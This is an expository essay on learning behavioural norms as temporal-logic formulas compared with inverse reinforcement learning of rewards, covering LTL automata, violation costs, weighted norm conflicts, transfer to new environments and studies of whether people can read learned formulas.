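# Learning Norms as Logical Rules and Temporal-Logic Formulas, and Whether They Transfer Better than Reward Functions

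## Norms, temporal logic and what counts as transfer

A norm is a standard for what an agent must, may or must not do in given circumstances. People learn most of their norms by watching others and being corrected. Researchers have built machines that learn in roughly the same way and store what they learn in one of two forms. A reward function gives a number to each situation, and the machine tries to get the highest total. A rule is an explicit statement in a symbolic language, such as "never recharge while wet". The question is whether rules carry over to new settings better than learned rewards do, and what disadvantages they have.

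### What a norm is, and why it is hard to store

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or avoid some action in some context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and enough of them demand it of each other. The second condition separates norms from habits. Taking milk in coffee is only a habit, however common, because nobody demands it of others, while queueing for the coffee is a norm because people do. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson defines a norm as an evaluative judgment of a behaviour, possibly given some context, and does not require a community. The difference matters for learning because a machine that watches a single demonstrator has no evidence about what a community demands.

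The first difficulty in storing norms is that they depend on context. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the answers applied to only one scene. Before a machine can look up what to do, it therefore has to identify its context, including the place, the time of day, the kind of event, and who is present and in what role. Agreement also varied, with prevalence ranging from 94% to 21% among the eight norms that people named most often for a scene. These findings are initial, but they count against any scheme that stores a short list of universal rules.

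Norms also conflict, and sometimes every available action breaks at least one. People handle this partly because demands come in degrees, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", so a machine needs to represent how strong a norm is as well as what it requires. People also break norms, so demonstrations contain violations, and an agent needs some idea of what to do after one. Prohibitions are harder to learn by observation alone. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out that compliance with a prohibition usually leaves nothing to see. For example, customers at an ice-cream stand do not visibly refrain from taking each other's cones. The other evidence comes from explicit instruction, the benefits and drawbacks of what people do, and approval and disapproval, but all of it is sparse.

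### Rewards and how machines infer them

Most work on learning norms from behaviour starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts under uncertainty. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. It usually has a reward function R as well. A policy picks the agent's action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected value of

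R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier.

Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain demonstrated behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe the usual procedure as a search for the reward that best distinguishes the demonstrator's trajectories from random ones. Transfer was always part of IRL's appeal, because a planner can use the learned reward to work out new behaviour in a different room, where a recording of the demonstration would be useless. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications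 from Demonstrations*, credit IRL with this advantage, although they prefer rules.

The objections to learning rewards are of different kinds. Kasenberg and Scheutz repeat two from earlier critics, that people find learned rewards hard to understand and correct, and that some moral and social goals have too much temporal structure for a reward to represent. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* adds that a reward learner acquires behaviour without any representation of the norm behind it, and so cannot notice that two norms conflict. The same paper also argues that IRL, unless it is extended, cannot pick out norms that hold for some people but not for others. For example, a learner that observed students and teachers in a classroom would conclude that the teacher is breaking the norms. This last objection is only partly about rewards, since a rule learner with no concept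 of a role would make the same mistake.

### Formulas about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) dates from 1977, when Amir Pnueli proposed it for checking computer programs. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, yes-or-no statements such as "the robot is in the kitchen". A labelling function maps each state of the world to the set of propositions that are true in it, so a robot's path turns into a sequence of such sets: {lab, charger}, then {lab}, then {kitchen}. A formula divides these sequences into those that satisfy it and those that do not. It can use the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and four temporal operators:

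- X p: p holds at the next step.
- G p: p holds now and at every later step ("always").
- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- p U q: q holds sooner or later, and p holds at every step until then ("until").

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give a robot the formula G(kitchen → X room), which means that whenever the robot is in the kitchen, it must be in the meeting room at the next step. The same specification includes ¬G epoxy, which is supposed to keep the robot off an epoxy floor but literally forbids only standing on it forever. The intended formula is surely G ¬epoxy, so even experts can misplace a negation in a precise language.

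Ordinary LTL describes infinite sequences, but demonstrations are finite. The finite-trace version, LTLf, keeps the same grammar, but *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) showed that some formulas change their meaning. On an infinite sequence, G F charger means that the robot returns to its charger again and again. On a finite one, the condition must also hold at the last step, which has no later steps, so the formula means only that the robot ends on its charger. Formulas that link one event to another keep their meaning. For example, *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) uses G(request → F coffee), which means that whenever someone requests coffee, the robot eventually delivers it.

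Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces yes-or-no propositions with thresholds on real-valued signals and lets the operators carry time intervals. With time in minutes, G[0,60] (distance ≤ radius) means that at every moment of the next hour, the robot's distance from the wifi router is at most the router's radius. An STL formula also gives each trajectory a satisfaction margin, which measures by how much the trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. For "always" (G), this is the smallest margin at any moment in the interval. If the radius is 20 metres and the robot's greatest distance is 17 metres, the margin is 3; if its greatest distance is 25 metres, the margin is −5. The STL literature calls this margin "robustness", which is easy to confuse with robustness to noisy data.

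### One rule, from sentence to product model

Take the rule "after stepping in water, dry off before recharging", which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had a program learn in a small gridworld of coloured tiles. With three propositions, for being on a water tile, a drying tile or a charger, it becomes

G(water → ((¬charger U drying) ∨ G ¬charger)).

The formula can be read aloud as "always, if the robot is in water, then either it stays off the charger until it reaches a drying tile, or it stays off the charger for good." The last clause is needed because "until" requires the robot to reach a drying tile eventually. Without that clause, a wet robot that never recharged would still have to dry itself. The English sentence leaves open whether it must, but the formula has to settle the point. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write the rule with operators that refer to the past: whenever the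 robot is on a charger and has been in water before, it has not touched water since it last visited a drying tile. The two versions allow the same paths.

The next step turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels one at a time and stores only what is needed to evaluate the formula. *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (2026) states that every LTLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. Three memory states are enough for the water rule.

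| Memory | Robot enters water | Enters drying tile | Enters charger | Enters any other tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | wet | clear | clear | clear |
| wet | wet | clear | broken | wet |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

The robot starts in "clear", and a path obeys the rule if it ends in "clear" or "wet". The memory amounts to two bits, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has recharged while wet.

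A reward that depends on the present tile alone cannot do this job, and a short argument proves it. Write w, d and c for the rewards on the water, drying and charger tiles. The path water–drying–charger obeys the rule and drying–water–charger breaks it, so the first should earn more:

w + γd + γ²c > d + γw + γ²c, which simplifies to w > d.

But drying–charger–water also obeys the rule, because the robot recharges before it gets wet, and water–charger–drying breaks it. Here

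d + γc + γ²w > w + γc + γ²d, which simplifies to d > w.

No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions, at any discount factor. (With no discounting, both comparisons are ties.)

Memory repairs the reward. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, made the point in 1996 with a robot that should earn a reward for coffee only if somebody had asked for it. One could put the whole history into the state, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. It is cheaper to store only the automaton's memory. The result is the product model, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and a memory state q. Its transitions, as *LANTERN* (2026) states them, are

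P′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where L is the labelling function and δ is the automaton's table. The robot moves exactly as it did before, and the memory follows along. A grid of 25 tiles becomes a model with 75 states. A penalty for entering "broken" now depends on the present state only, so ordinary planning methods work again, and *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves for monitors of this general type that a policy on the paired state suffices. The price is size. According to Brafman and colleagues, the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, though in most cases it stays manageable.

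This construction weakens the contrast between rules and rewards, because once somebody has built the product model, the rule is a reward function on it. An IRL system whose state already included "is wet" could also learn a suitable reward. The practical difference is that a rule learner has to discover what to remember, whereas a standard reward learner relies on a designer to have put that information in the state.

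Temporal logic also lacks operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. The formula G ¬p picks out the trajectories in which p never happens, and a robot with a dead battery satisfies it without being under any prohibition. Deontic logic adds the missing operators, which can be defined in terms of one another. An action is forbidden if omitting it is obligatory, and permitted if omitting it is not obligatory. Permission is hard to express as a temporal formula because "you may recharge here" rules out no trajectory. Attaching a context to a norm is also difficult. Malle and colleagues consider writing a norm as "if context C, then D(A)", where D is any of the three deontic types and A is an action, but they note that the ordinary "if … then" has unattractive properties here. For example, such a conditional is true whenever C is false, so in a town with no library it is true that everyone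 in the library must shout. They suggest instead a two-place operator D(A, C), whose value runs from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). Duties that arise only once somebody has violated another duty, called contrary-to-duty obligations, cause worse problems and need separate treatment.

### Five kinds of transfer

Transfer means applying what an agent learned in one setting to a different one. The settings can differ in at least five ways, and in each case something different must stay fixed for a formula to transfer.

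A **new layout** has the same kinds of tiles in different places. This is the easiest case for transferring a rule, since the water formula mentions no coordinates. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) bases its method on this split between a logical structure that holds across environments and low-level skills specific to each one. The vocabulary has to stay the same, and the robot has to be able to operate in the new layout while following the rule. If the new building has no drying tiles, a robot that steps in a puddle can never recharge again without breaking the rule.

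**New dynamics** means that the same actions have different effects, perhaps because the floor is more slippery. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a reward function fails when the dynamics change. An agent should reach a goal without touching a bad state. Action a₁ always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. Action a₂ reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there. For any p below 1, a₂ is the right choice, because a₁ never succeeds.

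Now try to say this with a reward of 1 for the goal, a penalty r for each step in a bad state, and γ = 0.8. Counting from the step after the choice, a₁ is worth 0.8 − r. A penalty of r at every step forever adds up to r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r, so a₂ is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr. The agent prefers a₂ when

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

With p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. Once p reaches 0.2, the left side can no longer be positive, and at p = 0.3 no penalty makes the agent choose correctly, because a bigger penalty lowers the value of the endless trap more than that of the single bump. The formula ¬bad U goal selects the right action at every p below 1. Littman and colleagues attribute the fix to one bit of memory that records whether a bad state has already occurred, so that only the first one incurs a penalty. By the same arithmetic, that version needs r above 0.8p/(1 − p), or about 0.34 at p = 0.3, so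 the penalty still has to change with p. The dependence disappears if the agent also forfeits the goal reward after a bad state, because a₁ then earns nothing and a₂ earns something at any p below 1.

Under new dynamics, the standard of success stays the same, but the agent has to plan or learn a new policy. The best achievable chance of success may also be lower, and in this example it falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

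An agent can add a norm expressed as a rule to a new task by conjunction. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treat a specification as a set of trajectories, so the conjunction of two specifications is the set of trajectories that belong to both. Adding two rewards instead gives a sum whose best policy can change greatly with their relative scale and the discount factor. Conjunction requires that both formulas use the same propositions in the same sense and that at least one possible trajectory satisfies both. If none does, a bare conjunction rejects every option equally and doesn't show which violation is less serious, whereas a sum of rewards still ranks the options, though not necessarily well.

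Transferring a norm to a **new agent or body** is difficult when its formula refers to the original agent's actions. In the cleaning domain of Kasenberg and Scheutz, some propositions describe the world, such as "the room is clean", and others record the robot's last action, such as "vacuum". A robot that mops can use a formula about the clean room, but a formula about vacuuming doesn't apply to it unless somebody decides what counts as the equivalent action. The norm must also apply to the new agent, and context-bound norms often don't. For example, the formula for a student's rule about raising a hand before speaking can be transferred unchanged to a teacher, who has no reason to follow it.

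With **new objects**, the agent has to apply its symbols to things it has never encountered, such as spilled oil or a charging pad of an unfamiliar make. The logic cannot help with this, so success depends entirely on the labelling function. If that function misses a puddle, the automaton stays in "clear", the robot recharges while wet, and the formula counts as satisfied. The other four kinds of transfer also depend on labelling, since a formula carries over only as far as the agent can still recognise its atomic propositions. Learned rewards often depend on recognised features too, such as "on a red tile", and misreading them causes similar errors. A comparison that gives the rule learner perfect labels and the reward learner only raw coordinates therefore measures the value of the labels at least as much as the value of the logic.

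## Interpretable apprenticeship learning and whether people can read the result

In 2016 Stuart Russell and two co-authors suggested using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to make machines behave as people want, including ethically. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz replied in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017) that learned rewards are hard to explain and correct, and cannot represent goals with a complex temporal structure. Two of the three then built a system that learns formulas instead of rewards.

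### The case against learned rewards

One complaint about reward functions is that they don't let a robot explain itself as people expect each other to. Someone might ask a robot in a queue how it learned to stand there, what it is waiting for, or how queues work. A reward function only assigns numbers to the robot's situations, so the robot can't use it to answer these questions. Correcting the robot is also difficult because the teacher has no stated principle to change.

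Arnold and colleagues illustrate the problem with a shopper who wants a trinket that costs $30 and values it at $60. Getting caught stealing it carries a penalty of 100. Buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of getting caught, so stealing is worth more whenever p is below 0.3. An IRL learner that watches this shopper will learn to shoplift. Arnold and colleagues admit that any learner that copies behaviour has this problem, but they think an opaque reward makes it harder to retrain the machine afterwards, for example by talking to it.

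They also doubt that learned rewards generalise well. An IRL learner gets data only from the situations its demonstrators enter, and norms exist partly so that nobody has to enter the forbidden ones. A rule such as "never enter the upper-left cell" covers that cell whether or not anyone has been near it. But this advantage depends on already having the rule, and a machine that has to infer it from behaviour starts from the same incomplete evidence as an IRL learner.

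Arnold and colleagues support the temporal complaint with a small counterexample. An agent moves between three states, A, B and C, and both A and C lead only to B. One norm requires the agent to go from A to B and then to C. The other requires it to go from C to B and then somewhere other than C, which means back to A. An obedient agent therefore runs A, B, C, B, A and so on, and its correct action at B depends on where it came from. For any reward on single transitions, some best policy always takes the same action at B, so no such reward can make obedience the only best policy. Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate of a fixed choice at half, but it is higher, because an agent that always goes from B to C keeps returning to B from C and breaks the second norm each time.

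The problem is the same as with the water rule, so the temporal complaint is correct, but it is easy to fix with one extra bit of memory once somebody knows what to remember. The complaint about explanation is a claim about human readers, and Arnold and colleagues offer no evidence that people understand formulas any better.

### Counting the steps to delete

Kasenberg and Scheutz give their learner a Markov decision process with known transition probabilities, a set of atomic propositions and a few recorded trajectories. The learner searches for a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) that explains the trajectories, so it must score candidate formulas. A yes-or-no score is too coarse. Under the formula G p ("p always holds"), a path on which p fails once would score the same as a path on which p never holds. And where some failure of p is unavoidable, every policy would have zero probability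 of satisfying the formula.

They use a *violation cost* instead, which is the smallest discounted number of time steps that one would have to delete from a trajectory τ to make the rest satisfy the formula φ:

Viol(τ) = min Σ γᵗ,

where the sum runs over the deleted steps t, and the minimum is over all sets of steps whose removal leaves a path that satisfies φ.

Suppose that, under the water rule with γ = 0.9, the robot steps in water at step 1, onto a charger at step 2, and then dries off. Deleting either step repairs the path, and deleting the later one gives the smaller penalty, 0.9² = 0.81. If the wet robot instead stays on the charger for steps 2, 3 and 4, deleting all three gives a penalty of about 2.2, while deleting the step in the water gives only 0.9. The penalty is therefore 0.9, and more time on the charger doesn't increase it. The penalty for violating a plain prohibition grows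 with the length of the violation, but for a rule with a trigger it can stop growing, because deleting the trigger repairs the path however long the violation lasts.

To compute the expected cost of a policy, Kasenberg and Scheutz extend the product model. At each step there is now a second choice, "keep" or "suspend", besides the robot's ordinary action. With "keep", the automaton reads the new label as usual. With "suspend", its memory stays as it was, and the step costs 1. When a wet robot moves onto a charger, for example, "keep" sends the memory to "broken" for good, while "suspend" leaves it at "wet". The expected cost V from environment state s and memory state q satisfies

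V(s, q) = Σₐ π(a | s, q) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · min{1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, δ(q, L(s′)))}.

The first term in the minimum is the cost of suspending and the second is the cost of keeping. States from which the formula can no longer be satisfied have a fixed cost of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Without that condition, keeping would always have zero cost, and so would every formula.

A low violation cost is not enough to make a formula a good explanation. "Always true" costs nothing on any path, and it explains nothing. The learner therefore subtracts the cost that a robot choosing its actions at random would incur, so the best scores are strongly negative and belong to formulas that the demonstrator satisfies much better than chance. (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a maximum-entropy model of the demonstrator for a similar purpose.)

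Kasenberg and Scheutz measure the demonstrator's cost in two ways. For the *state-based* objective, they find the lowest-cost deletions from the recorded states and assume random behaviour after the recording ends. For the *action-based* objective, they note which actions the demonstrator chose in each pair of environment and memory states, then compute the expected cost for a robot that picks at random among those actions, or among all available actions where there is no record. Unlike the state-based score, which depends on what happened, the action-based score depends on what the demonstrator could have expected to happen.

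Kasenberg and Scheutz also minimise formula length, counted in symbols, as a second objective. The result is a list of formulas that no other candidate beats on both fit and length, and a person has to choose among them. They search by genetic programming, which treats formulas as trees, swaps and mutates their branches, and keeps the better formulas. Each run evolved 100 formulas over 50 generations, with 20 runs for each objective. They considered only formulas that begin with "always".

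### Two small worlds

The first test world, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to the bad one, while "notry" always leads to the bad one. In three recordings of ten steps each, the demonstrator followed G good and so tried at every step, but almost never succeeded.

With the state-based objective, 18 of the 20 runs returned "always false", and only two returned G good. The two formulas are equally long and score nearly the same, because a record of almost constant failure fits an agent pursuing G good about as well as one pursuing a formula that can't be satisfied. With the action-based objective, all 20 runs listed G good, but they did so because it was the shortest formula. Some longer formulas scored better, so a designer who chose by fit alone would have picked the wrong one. For example, G(good ∨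 X good), which requires a good state at least every other step, scored −0.94, better than the true rule's −0.46.

CleaningWorld has 77 states, which combine the amount of dirt in a room with the charge of a vacuuming robot's battery. The demonstrator followed G((X vacuum) U roomClean), which requires it to keep vacuuming until the room is clean, but its battery was too small for that, so it had to stop and recharge. The three recordings were identical because the world is deterministic. They ended with one unit of dirt still on the floor, so the learner never saw a clean room. Both objectives still returned formulas about a clean room in every run.

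| Formula | Symbols | State-based score | Action-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G roomClean | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 |
| G F roomClean | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 |
| G((X vacuum) U roomClean), the true rule | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 |

The search found the true rule but left it off the final list because G F roomClean is shorter and scores better on both objectives. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas, particularly G roomClean, may describe the behaviour better because they produce the same trajectories with fewer symbols.

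That is reasonable for G roomClean in this room, but the three formulas would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. If people kept making new messes, a robot following G F roomClean could leave each one for a week without violating the formula, whereas under G roomClean every time step with a dirty room would be a violation. The true rule mentions vacuuming, so it would not suit a robot that mops. A good score in the training room therefore does not show which formula to use in another room.

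The method is also slow. The action-based runs took about six minutes in the two-state world and a little over nine hours in CleaningWorld, where the state-based runs took more than five hours. Kasenberg and Scheutz expect much larger problems to be intractable. They concede that a reward function could represent the goal in both worlds and that IRL might recover it easily and probably faster. They present the experiments as evidence that the method works, not that it beats IRL. They say that learned formulas can be applied to new problems, but they did not try any in a new environment.

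### Norms with weights

A single formula also gives a robot no way to choose between norms when it cannot satisfy them all. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) gives each norm its own automaton and a weight, which is the penalty for suspending that norm for one step. The robot then looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty. In the paper's example, another vacuuming robot shares two rooms with a person. The weights are 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting someone who is talking, 200 for not damaging itself and 40,000 for not letting anyone get injured, with a discount factor of 0.99.

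When the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps, the penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so it waits. In another case, the robot finds broken glass and cannot warn the person, who enters the room with probability 0.125 at each step. The penalty for ignoring the glass for a single step is at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

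In the last scenario the robot can warn the person, who is probably on the phone. Interrupting has an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor forever has a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total, 103.96, is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass. This result depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.995, the penalty for leaving the glass forever is 200 and the total rises to 203.98, so the robot should vacuum instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting future wrongs debatable. The formulas stay readable, but the robot's decision depends on numbers that are as hard to justify as those in a reward function.

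The computation also grows exponentially with the number of norms. With 20 norms, every physical action comes with 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of "keep" and "suspend".

In this system a designer sets the weights. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) learn them from behaviour, with the formulas given. Their program adjusts the weights until the policy they imply is as close as possible to the demonstrator's, measured by relative entropy. They tested it on a 3 × 3 grid where the agent starts in the bottom-left corner and aims to spend its time in a good cell at the top left while avoiding a bad cell in between. They also gave the learner two decoy norms the demonstrator did not have, "avoid the good cell" and "stay in the bad cell".

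| Demonstrator's weights (good cell, avoid bad) | Demonstrator's behaviour | Learned weights (good cell, avoid bad, two decoys) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | goes straight through the bad cell | 0.668, 0.332, 0, 0 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | goes round through the centre | 0.324, 0.673, 0.002, 0 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | goes round by the far side | 0.082, 0.898, 0, 0.019 |
| 0.06, 0.94 | gives up on the good cell | 0, 0.934, 0.066, 0 |

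In the first three cases the learned weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly, although they were sometimes far from the demonstrator's own weights, because a wide range of weights leads to the same route. An agent will go straight through the bad cell if avoiding it matters less than about 1.8 times as much as reaching the good one, so its route shows only that the ratio is below this threshold.

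The fourth case shows how this could affect transfer. The demonstrator wanted to reach the good cell but thought the risk too high, while the learner inferred that the demonstrator wanted to avoid the good cell. The learned policy was wrong in a few cells, which Kasenberg and Scheutz attribute to a tuning parameter. In a new grid without a bad cell, the error would be much larger, because the demonstrator would head for the good cell and the learner would avoid it. Kasenberg and Scheutz write that norms in logic generalise better to new worlds that share the same propositions, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that their violation cost, which measures how long a violation lasts, probably does not match how bad violations of real moral norms are. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) leaves learning the formulas and their weights together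 to future work.

### Norm learning against reward learning

The group's most direct comparison with IRL concerns consent. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) presents a task in which a robot should care for a patient if and only if the patient's last signal was a request for care. At each step the patient gives or withdraws consent, each with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The robot's state includes the present signal and whether the robot has just given care, but not the patient's current wish.

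Kasenberg and colleagues used a planner that followed the correct formula to produce 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, then trained a standard IRL algorithm on them. In all 500 trials, the resulting robot chose the wrong action in 30% to 70% of its steps. A robot choosing by coin toss would be wrong about half the time. The result confirms that a reward without memory cannot represent this norm, but it does not show that a rule learner can find it. They did not run their own method on the task because it would take a long time to find a formula this complex.

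Kasenberg and colleagues argue that a designer who doesn't yet know the norm cannot know which part of the history matters, and so wouldn't know to add the patient's last signal to the state. They accept that a reward learner might discover this for itself, for example with a recurrent neural network, though with less hope of explaining what it learned.

The reply is sound, but it is weaker for their own example. Someone has already told the learner to label "consent given" and "consent withdrawn", and anyone who knew those labels mattered would probably have thought of storing the latest signal. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having suitable propositions.

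They also tested the reverse case, in which the demonstrator has no norm. In each of 50 trials they gave every cell of a 4 × 4 grid a random reward, recorded an agent that maximised it, and had their program explain the recordings with formulas. In many of the trials, a robot that followed the learned formula collected nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. From this they argue that looking for norms does little harm if the demonstrator was maximising a reward, whereas looking for a reward can fail badly if the demonstrator was following a norm. The evidence for the first claim comes from the same grid in which the program learned. The propositions in the formulas also referred to individual cells, so a formula about "cell 2,3" would be no use in a new layout.

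### Can people read the formulas?

Readability is the advantage researchers most often claim for learned rules, and Kasenberg and Scheutz put "interpretable" in their title. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence behind such claims and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable or something similar. Three cited research on human understanding, and none tested whether anyone other than their authors could interpret the results.

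They then ran a test with 62 adults, most from a pool of volunteers and some from research groups that work on formal logic. The participants saw maps for a grid version of capture the flag, each with a specification in signal temporal logic (STL) for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, which meant staying clear of the red agents, reaching the flag and bringing it home. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Each person judged 30 cases after practising with feedback, and correct answers earned extra money. The specifications appeared as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees.

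Participants' average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This was better than the 33% expected from guessing randomly among the three answers, but slightly worse than the 50% expected from always answering "valid", since half of the specifications were valid.

Participants also leaned towards approval. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly and misjudged those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This habit is dangerous for anyone checking learned rules, because a faulty rule usually permits plenty of good behaviour along with the bad.

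Participants who knew more about formal methods scored slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28). However, the 13 who knew the field well were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred the English text, but it did not make them significantly more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols were not the only problem.

These results apply only partly to the formulas that Kasenberg and Scheutz learned. The specifications in the experiment had between 17 and 49 symbols, while the formulas in CleaningWorld had between two and five. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of length within that range, only a slight trend towards more errors, but they did not test anything as short as G roomClean. Their task was also harder than saying what a formula means, because participants had to consider everything it permits on a particular map. The study didn't ask anyone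 to read a reward function, so it doesn't show that rewards are any easier to check.

Even short formulas can mislead. In two runs, the CleaningWorld search returned G F(undock U roomClean), which is equivalent to G F roomClean because "undock until the room is clean" is true whenever the room is already clean. The word "undock" therefore has no effect, but a reader who took the formula at face value would think the robot had learned something about leaving its charger.

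Other studies suggest that such misreadings are common. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) questioned the belief that LTL is easy to understand because it is a small language. In four rounds of study over three years, their research group at Brown University tested more than 150 students and 29 researchers who already knew LTL. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes one frequent mistake, thinking that "x until y" requires x to stop when y begins. A reader who made this mistake with the water rule would conclude that the robot must be on a charger at the moment it reaches a drying tile.

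Siu and colleagues reanalysed the group's data and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. The group's task was easier, since people only had to judge, yes or no, whether a given sequence satisfied a formula. Again, people had the most trouble when the correct answer was no.

Siu's laboratory later tried to improve the results by making people work through examples. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 participants ten specifications each, 43 to 97 symbols long, and asked whether each was valid or invalid. One group simply answered. The other two had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid", and one of these groups also had software that checked whether each path satisfied the specification. Average accuracy was 65%, and the three groups did not differ significantly, so drawing examples evidently did not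 make people better at finding a losing path when one existed. The 65% is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it is not comparable with the earlier 45%, because the earlier study offered three answers and used shorter specifications.

More recent work avoids the need to read formulas. Prasad and colleagues built PICK, a system that starts from an English sentence and has a language model propose several formulas for it. PICK adds variants that contain common misconceptions, finds sequences of events that satisfy one candidate but not another, and asks a person whether each sequence is acceptable. In a trial with people who knew essentially no LTL, the median number of judgements was between 8 and 13, depending on the number of candidates. If no candidate remains, PICK reports that. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) takes a similar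 approach to learning formulas over finite sequences. The teacher labels sequences and, when able, answers questions in ordinary language. There are millions of candidate formulas, and each label removes every one that conflicts with it.

This weakens the argument from readability, since a reward learner could also ask people to judge behaviour. But logic still makes it possible to compute exactly where two candidate rules disagree, and an example of the disagreement need not be something the demonstrator ever did. A sequence in which a room stays dirty for a week before the robot cleans it would distinguish G roomClean from G F roomClean, both of which Kasenberg and Scheutz's program left on its list.

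## Adding a learned rule to a known task in a gridworld

Kasenberg and Scheutz had their program find a single formula to explain everything a demonstrator did. More often, a robot already has a task and somebody wants to add a rule to it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues designed their 2018 experiment around this case. A robot on a grid of coloured tiles must already reach a charger without touching lava. Its operator also wants it not to recharge while wet, and shows it five example paths. The program has to work out the missing rule from these paths, and the robot then combines the rule with its old task.

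### A reward that fails when a charger disappears

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues first show how a learned reward can fail. They remove the water and drying tiles from the grid and learn the simpler task, "recharge and avoid lava", by maximum-entropy IRL. This method assumes that a demonstrator is more likely to take paths with higher reward, and otherwise assumes as little as possible. The learned reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no features, such as whether a tile is lava or a charger. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot maximising this reward goes round the lava and recharges. But when they remove the top left charger and keep the same reward, the route with the highest reward runs through lava, even though there is a safe route to another charger.

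A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot earns 1 for recharging once and loses r for stepping on lava. A shortcut crosses lava at step 2 and reaches a charger at step 4, so it is worth 0.69⁴ − 0.69²r, or about 0.227 − 0.476r. A safe route to a nearer charger takes five steps and is worth 0.156, so the robot avoids the lava if r is above 0.15. On a new map without that charger, the safe route takes ten steps and is worth 0.024, so r has to be above 0.42. A learned penalty of 0.3 would therefore keep the robot off the lava on the original map but not on the new one.

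The lava example is a weaker objection to rewards than it looks. In the simplified version, a penalty of 1 works on every map, because nothing that happens after the robot touches lava can be worth more than 0.69. A good reward therefore exists, but the demonstrations don't single it out. If none of them touches lava, they set a minimum for the penalty but no maximum. Maximum-entropy IRL then fits slightly better with every increase in the penalty, so the final number depends on when the program stops or how strongly it favours small weights. Littman and colleagues' slippery-floor example is a stronger objection, because no penalty on the present state works there once slips are common enough. The lava example shows only that one map can leave a reward under-determined, the problem that later proofs about reward transfer address.

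The comparison is also uneven because the IRL robot had to learn to avoid lava, while the programmer gave that rule to the rule-learning robot in the main experiment.

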